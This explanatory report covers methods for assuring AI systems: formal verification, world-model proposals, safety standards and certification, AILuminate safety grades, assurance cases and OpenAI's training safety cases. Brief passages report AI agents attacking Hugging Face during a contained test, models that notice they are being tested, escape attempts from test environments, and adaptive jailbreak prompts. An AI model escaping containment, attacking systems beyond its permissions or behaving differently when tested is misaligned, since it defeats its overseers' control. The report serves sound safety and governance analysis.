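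Engineers can also check the structure of a whole workflow before anyone uses it. AgentProof represents a workflow as a graph and tests, for example, whether an agent can reach a sensitive step without a person's approval. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 55% failed a rule of this kind. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it can't cover steps an agent makes up while running.

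### Quoting a term and choosing one

If the model only picks a row from the shop's current policy database, as with the forty paragraphs, the shop can guarantee that every refund term is an exact quotation from that database. This would have prevented the answer Jake Moffatt received.

The shop can't guarantee that the row answers the customer's question. For example, a customer who has ordered shoes and headphones might write, "How long do I have to return these?" The database doesn't record which product she means, so the model may pick the wrong row and show her a genuine refund term for the other product.

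Software can reduce how often the model has to choose. If the order contains one product and only one row applies, the software can display that row directly. If the order contains two products, the software can show pictures of both and let the customer click on one. The shop still has to test how well the model handles the remaining questions, and those tests give a statistical bound at best.

### The 4/δ bound

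When a checker rejects a proof, the software usually sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again. To estimate how long this takes, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, divide the process into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats), and having a solver check the result. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and the system retries the same stage after a failure.

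A stage then takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so all four take

$$\mathbb{E}[n]=\frac1\delta+\frac1\delta+\frac1\delta+\frac1\delta=\frac4\delta$$

With $\delta=0.5$, this is 8 attempts. The derivation is correct, but another passage in the paper gives $4/\delta-3$, which would mean a model that never fails gets through four stages in one attempt. The result is an average rather than an upper limit on any one run, and at $\delta=0.5$ about 36% of runs need more than 8 attempts.

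The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is above zero and the same at every stage, that attempts are independent, and that the process never has to go back a stage. The table shows how the expected number of attempts changes when some of these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, with $\delta=0.5$ | 8 |
| Half of the tasks have $\delta=0.9$ and half have $\delta=0.1$ | 22 |
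| $\delta=0.5$, but any failure sends the process back to the first stage | 30 |
| One task in twenty has no chance of success | Infinite |

All three failures are plausible. A missing invariant may mean that the code needs rewriting, which sends the process back to the start. Some programs are wrong and have no valid proof. The success rates that Dantas and colleagues cite to support their choice of $\delta$ also range from 36% to 88% across tasks and systems.

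Those rates are also averages over many problems, so they don't show the chance of success on each one. Baldur, a system that writes proofs, succeeded on 47.9% of theorems at the first attempt. It might have a 47.9% chance on each theorem, in which case retrying works well, or it might always prove 47.9% of them and never the rest, in which case retrying is useless. The theorem about retrying assumes the first case, but a first-attempt score is consistent with both.

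The paper reports more than 90,000 trials that matched the prediction, but none of them involved a language model. For each trial, a program drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. The match confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence for the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work. They acknowledge that $\delta$ may drift during a long session, and suggest that operators monitor it and reset the conversation if it falls.

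None of this weakens the guarantee on accepted code, because a loop that runs too long wastes money but still accepts only proved code. The shop could measure how many attempts its own tasks take, set a limit, and pass any unsolved tasks to a programmer.

### How good is the evidence on agents?

The 2026 review by Dantas and colleagues is the broadest assessment of this kind of work for agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies of how to specify, verify or enforce the safety of an agent's plans. None of the approaches had all five qualities that they looked for:

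- soundness
- completeness, roughly the ability to deal with whole plans and not only single steps
- scalability to realistic tasks
- semantic grounding, meaning that the formal rules capture what people intended
- preserved usefulness

The verified systems typically handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a real programming task may need hundreds. The review also found that a system can block individual unsafe actions and still fail to complete the task safely.

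Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scheme from medicine, to rate the evidence for the field's nine main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of these claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting. One of them, that models translate English into planning problems with low accuracy, is already out of date.

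The other two claims were graded Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. That study is from 2024, and the reviewers made no deduction for age. They also started every claim at the top grade, whereas GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low. They say readers who prefer the stricter rule should lower each grade by one level.

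GRADE suits measured effects better than proofs. The claim that enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains is graded Very Low, partly because it rests on only two studies. But Agent-C's 100% follows from its design if the software is correct, so an engineer could check it by examining the code. Repeating the experiment would be more useful for measuring how many tasks the agent still completes.

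One person selected the review's 38 studies. When three authors later screened 37 records from a repeated search, they agreed well ($\kappa=0.81$) but found 11 relevant records that the review had missed. The review also omits CaMeL, and its main search terms don't include prompt injection or information flow. Including CaMeL probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, since it completes fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant and relies on hand-written rules.

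### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same strategy to AI systems that act in the physical world, including future systems more capable than people. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for such systems, because conditions change and an attacker may find inputs that the testers missed. Their proposal has three components:

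- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model is necessary because harm usually depends on an output's effects in the world. A program can check that a refund message quotes the policy without any information about the customer. But proving that a robot never injures anyone requires predicting where its arm will go and who might be standing there.

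Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The shop's rule about quoting from its database comes close to level 5, since it holds whatever the customers do.

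People are too complicated to model accurately, so the proposal treats their behaviour as a set of possibilities and requires the proof to hold for each one. If the car is safe whether or not a pedestrian stops, the verifier doesn't have to predict what the pedestrian will do. This makes the result more reliable, but a car that allows for everything a pedestrian could do may hardly be able to move.

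### Objections to modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises this programme in detail. He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. He considers the systems involved in the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, far too complex to model accurately enough. Even with perfect equations, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions, such as the state of a human body.

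Dalrymple and colleagues had already addressed a version of this objection. They agree about starting conditions, and note that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to people. But they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a property proved for the model holds in reality with a probability of at least

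$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. But $\epsilon$ has to be estimated from observation, so the guarantee again depends on future conditions resembling past ones.

They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, so an accurate model of the world must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because the system would need to predict only the results of its chosen plan, while the verifier has to cover every action the system might take. People might also be unable to audit the model, even if it is accurate.

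Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. That is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong enough. Dickson's objection is also much weaker for software, where the "world" may be a database and a payment service that engineers have already specified.

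### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple designed the programme and ran it from its start in 2024. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

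Dalrymple later stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November of that year, he explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also argued that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

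Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for training into open-source tools that would help large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

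By mid-2026, the programme had laid groundwork but had not delivered guaranteed systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page highlights a team working on medicine supply chains. The team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses. The page describes no AI system in commercial use with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA had fully funded the work on tools, and its call for teams to build and attack verified security software was open until 1 July 2026.

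The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure. But ARIA has also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that control physical processes. The first round will continue to its scheduled end. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, which would test Dickson's objection much more directly than a verified firewall.

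## Standards, certification and assurance cases

The shop could now have some good evidence about its assistant. It can prove that the assistant only quotes the policy, and it can check thousands of answers to measure how often the assistant picks the wrong row. But its insurer didn't see any of this work and might find it hard to tell the results from marketing claims.

In other industries, buyers can rely on a product without testing it themselves. European regulators, for example, specify what a car's brakes must do, how to test them and what stopping distance is acceptable. An outside body oversees the tests, and the manufacturer must report dangerous faults that appear later. The table shows to what extent these elements existed for language models in late 2026.

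| Element | Refund assistant | Language models in general |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed property | No invented refund terms | Shared definitions of harmful content, but none of truthfulness |
| Agreed test method | A random sample, judged by people who know the policy | General testing standards and one widely known safety test |
| Acceptance threshold | At most 1 failure in 10,000 answers | Grades that mostly compare models with each other |
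| Independent assessor | Somebody whom neither the shop nor the vendor employs | Certifiers of company procedures, and early state schemes |
| Duty to report failures | The shop tells its insurer about every error | An EU duty for the most capable models, and partial duties in the US |

### Standards for procedures and for properties

Most published standards govern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, audit itself and correct any problems. An outside certifier can check all of this, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for any system. If a shop recorded that its assistant invents a term in 1 answer out of 100, and its managers formally accepted that risk, the shop could probably still get the certificate.

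The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Common methods make results easier to compare, but the tester still has to choose the property to test and the pass mark. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It comes closest to specifying a measurable property, since the label a network assigns either can or can't change within a given region of inputs. But the user chooses the region, so two companies could follow the same standard and prove robustness over very different regions.

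NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance that recommends testing throughout a system's life. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy are much more specific, because privacy already had an exact definition.

European standards will matter more because they have legal force. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It leaves the details to standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements. A standard that covers both hiring and exam marking can hardly set a single error rate, so providers will probably have to choose a figure and justify it.

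*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten standards, laws and other instruments. The table shows some of the paper's scores for five of them. "Market signal" means a result that buyers can use to choose between products.

| Instrument | Real-world impact | Measurement | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | None |
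| NIST's framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark | None | Strong | Partial | None |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The scores are the team's own judgements, but the difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and HELM Safety is plausible. Under ISO/IEC 42001, somebody outside the company checks its procedures, while HELM Safety measures the model's behaviour but does not lead to a binding decision.

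### AILuminate's safety grades

The nearest thing to a common safety grade is AILuminate, a benchmark run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Its technical report, *AILuminate* (2025), describes an official test with 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. Some prompts imitate a user who openly asks for something harmful, and others imitate one who uses simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

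Several language models jointly judge whether each answer violates the written definition of a hazard. MLCommons keeps the details of these judges secret so that developers can't use them as a filter to get a perfect score. The system's score $S$ is the percentage of its answers that the judges mark as violations, and most grades depend on the ratio

$$S^*=\frac{S}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference.

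| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | $S$ is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | $S^*$ is at most 0.5 |
| Good | $S^*$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ is 3 or more |

Four of the five grades depend on how other models perform. Suppose the reference score is 1% and a vendor's model scores 0.4%, which earns a grade of Very Good. If the reference later improves to 0.2%, the vendor's model drops to Fair even though its answers haven't changed. This is reasonable for a buyer comparing products, but the insurer needs to know how often the model fails.

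Of the MLCommons grades, only Excellent has a fixed limit, which is 12 violations in 12,000 answers. That is ten times the rate the shop would accept. Even a run with no violations would support an upper bound on the true rate of only about 1 in 4,000, and only for prompts like those in the test. MLCommons also grades each hazard from a much smaller sample. A model could earn an Excellent for self-harm with one violation in 1,000 answers, and a model with a true rate of 0.3% would have one violation or fewer about one time in five.

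The judges' errors are a larger problem. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they raise many false alarms. According to the report, comparing each model with a reference that has the same bias substantially reduces the effect on grades. The comparison helps, but false alarms add to both scores, and dividing one score by the other doesn't cancel them. For example, if the judges catch every violation and also flag 2% of the acceptable answers, those false alarms will still affect the result.

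| | True rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | | 4.0% | |
| Model A | 0.5% | Very Good | 2.5% | Good |
| Model B | 7% | Poor | 8.9% | Fair |

The false alarms move both models' results towards the middle, so a careful developer gets less credit than it deserves and a careless one gets more. According to the report, the uncertainty around a result can span several grades.

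The test is also narrow. Each conversation has only one prompt, and the benchmark leaves out bias. For medical, legal and financial advice, the judges check for a disclaimer but not whether the advice is true. An assistant that wrongly told the customer with the shoes she had 60 days would probably pass.

Skilled attackers are outside the scope too. In a preliminary study for the same project, the testing company PRISM Eval used a program that adapted its prompts to the model under attack. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark for such attacks, but its report covers mainly open-weight models, without naming them.

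MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a practice version of the main test that uses the official judges on about half of the full prompt set. This helps developers find faults, but it also lets them submit whichever version of their system happened to score best. MLCommons sensibly requires a company that advertises its grade to state the system, language, benchmark version and date, so a buyer at least knows what the grade refers to.

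### What the law requires

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers may do the assessment themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. The shop's assistant isn't high-risk, so the law would require little more than telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

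Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting all kinds of AI failure, like the one aviation has for accidents. California does require developers of the largest models to report the most serious incidents, and it also provides for a registry of auditors. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. Connecticut has gone further towards checking the systems themselves, with a law signed in June 2026 that creates a pilot scheme in which independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet state-defined safety and governance objectives.

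Auditors need criteria as well as a registry that determines who may audit and an annual deadline. In financial audits, accounting rules define revenue, so two auditors with the same books should reach similar totals. An auditor of a language model could check whether the developer followed its own safety policy, but a company that promised little would pass most easily. An auditor who used ISO/IEC 42001 instead would mostly examine procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that such standards inform the company's approach, which is a weaker commitment than having an outsider check compliance.

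The shop would be easier to audit than OpenAI because its four requirements include figures for the answer rate and for unequal refusals, which an auditor could check by counting responses in a fresh sample. Nobody has agreed on comparable figures for a general chatbot.

OpenAI has asked for more regulation. Writing as the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) called for compulsory national safety requirements based on what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports a separate proposal for international standards, in which the company asked for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Auditors need such definitions, but a company with a stake in the result shouldn't write them alone.

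### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification could reward careful companies before the law catches up. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for any of them. A vendor that spends heavily on testing has the same problem if its competitors make identical claims. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

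Publishing more information doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives competitors and lawyers a list of them, a risk that companies can avoid by keeping quiet. The team therefore wants independent bodies to verify the evidence and publish a result that buyers can compare. These bodies would certify the complete system in use rather than the model alone. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already have, and each higher tier would require more evidence that the system benefits people.

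The best precedent for certifying language models is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data. Large buyers started asking suppliers for a SOC 2 report, and suppliers who wanted the business got one, although no law required it.

An obvious objection to certification is its cost. The team replies that leading developers already run evaluations and keep incident records, so certifiers would mainly need to standardise and check them. That may be true of OpenAI, but the shop has no such records, and checking thousands of answers is expensive with or without a certificate. If the lowest tier is cheap enough for every shop, it may be just another review of paperwork.

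Certification could also keep a poor test in use. OpenAI abandoned the faulty SWE-bench Verified, but if buyers' contracts had required a score on it, vendors would have had a reason to keep using it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose revising the thresholds at regular intervals. This should help, although certificates from different years would then mean different things, and companies that had paid for an old certificate might resist the change.

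False assurance is the most serious risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to securities that later failed. The team recognises that the AI industry could gain similar influence over its certifiers. It asks for governance in the public interest, disclosure of conflicts, and regular checks that different certifiers reach the same verdict, although certifiers who all use the same faulty test can agree and still be wrong.

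The proposal seems strongest for narrow claims. An outsider could certify today that a named version of the refund assistant quotes only the policy database. Evidence of benefit is much harder to get, because it requires estimating what would have happened to customers without the assistant. A general seal for "trustworthy AI" would put the reliable and unreliable parts under one label.

### An assurance case for the refund assistant

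Where no standard sets a pass mark, a developer can still set out its whole argument for outsiders to examine. An assurance case starts with a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but the paper finds significant limitations in the versions that AI alignment researchers have proposed.

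The shop's main claim could be that the assistant is acceptable for answering refund questions under the current policy.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund term shown is an exact quotation from the policy database | A review of the short program that displays it | The database may be out of date |
| At most 1 answer in 10,000 quotes the wrong row | 30,000 randomly chosen answers, all correct | Staff may have missed errors, and January's questions may differ |
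| The refusal rates for valid requests in English and Spanish differ by at most two points | Staff checks of requests in both languages | The sample contains few Spanish requests |
| The assistant in use is the one the shop tested | A contract that requires notice of changes, and a log of versions and settings | The vendor may change its serving software without saying so |
| The shop will find and correct new errors | A weekly check of 600 answers, and a complaints address | A misinformed customer may never complain |

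Setting out the argument this way makes the links between the rows easier to see. If the log shows that the vendor changed the model on Tuesday, the 30,000 answers no longer support the second sub-claim, even though nobody has found an error.

It also shows how doubts accumulate. Suppose a reviewer thinks each sub-claim is 95% likely to be true. All five could then be true together with a probability as low as 75%, since

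$$1-5\times0.05=0.75$$

Even if all five are true, the main claim may not follow. None of them covers privacy, so an assistant that read out other customers' addresses could satisfy all five.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, which gives them a reason to select favourable evidence. They might include a good test result from March and leave out a bad one from January. They could do this without lying if they sincerely believed the January result was unusual.

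In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, since people who set out to prove it safe tend to find evidence that it is.

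The shop could follow her advice by paying an outsider to look for flaws in the assurance case, with access to every test the shop has run. It could also record each test before running it, so that a missing result would be obvious. These steps cost little compared with the testing.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The largest developers have begun to take up the idea. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

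The proposed guidelines followed several security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be contained. The guidelines cover containment, live monitoring and records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this would block the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models.

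Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could stop the training run. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

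Giving each manager a veto is a real safeguard, because one doubtful reviewer can block the model. But the managers all work for the company that wants the model, so the veto does little to prevent a bias towards favourable evidence. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from the researchers but still belongs to the same organisation.

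OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape its test environment, which is close to what Leveson recommended. A successful escape would decisively refute the containment claim, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence for it, since a later model may be better at escaping.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. At the first limit, they would have to show they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI said pausing its own training in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind.

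To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of $N$ tokens the probability $P$, its perplexity is

$$P^{-1/N}$$

and lower is better. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in a million. If one divides the sentence into three tokens, its perplexity is 100. If the other divides it into six, its perplexity is 10, although both predicted the sentence equally well. A fair comparison needs the same text and the same unit of length.

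OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they also miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company has proposed a property and a measure, but the industry would still need a common method and somebody independent to apply it.

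### What practitioners accept

In the meantime, organisations are deciding for themselves what to trust. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, about using generative AI to build software. They largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else, but they differed on the grounds for believing that a system meets this standard. The researchers sorted these grounds into four kinds.

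| Ground for trust | Example from the interviews | Equivalent for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operational: it works in use | An airline planning company measures the results of its crew schedules | Weekly checks of real answers |
| Engineering: it passed staged tests and reviews | A consultant divides an underwater vehicle's mission into about 250 parts and takes each one seriously | Tests of every change before release |
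| Statistical: its errors stay within a limit | A defence architect accepts varied wording if the facts are correct | A bound of 1 in 10,000 |
| Containment: it can't do much harm | A government team never lets the model see real personal data | A program that displays only policy text |

Organisations often combined these approaches. Operational trust suits tasks where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage. Operational trust alone would be a poor basis for the refund assistant, because a customer who reads "60 days" may not discover the error until she tries to return the shoes on day 45. Containment works even if the model is unreliable, but it requires extra software and covers only the harms that the software can block.

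A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write a program and another to write its safety checks, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own code. This is sensible, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

The researchers recruited some participants from their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common each view is. The interviews also concern software development more than chatbots, but they suggest that formal assurance is scarce even where people are used to it. The driver-assistance architect whose target is $10^{-8}$ failures per hour said his field doesn't yet have the tools or methods to make assurance cases for such systems. He now plans to collect evidence over four or five software releases, because a single release can't provide enough.

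The underwater consultant said engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its automatic kill switch had to stop it.
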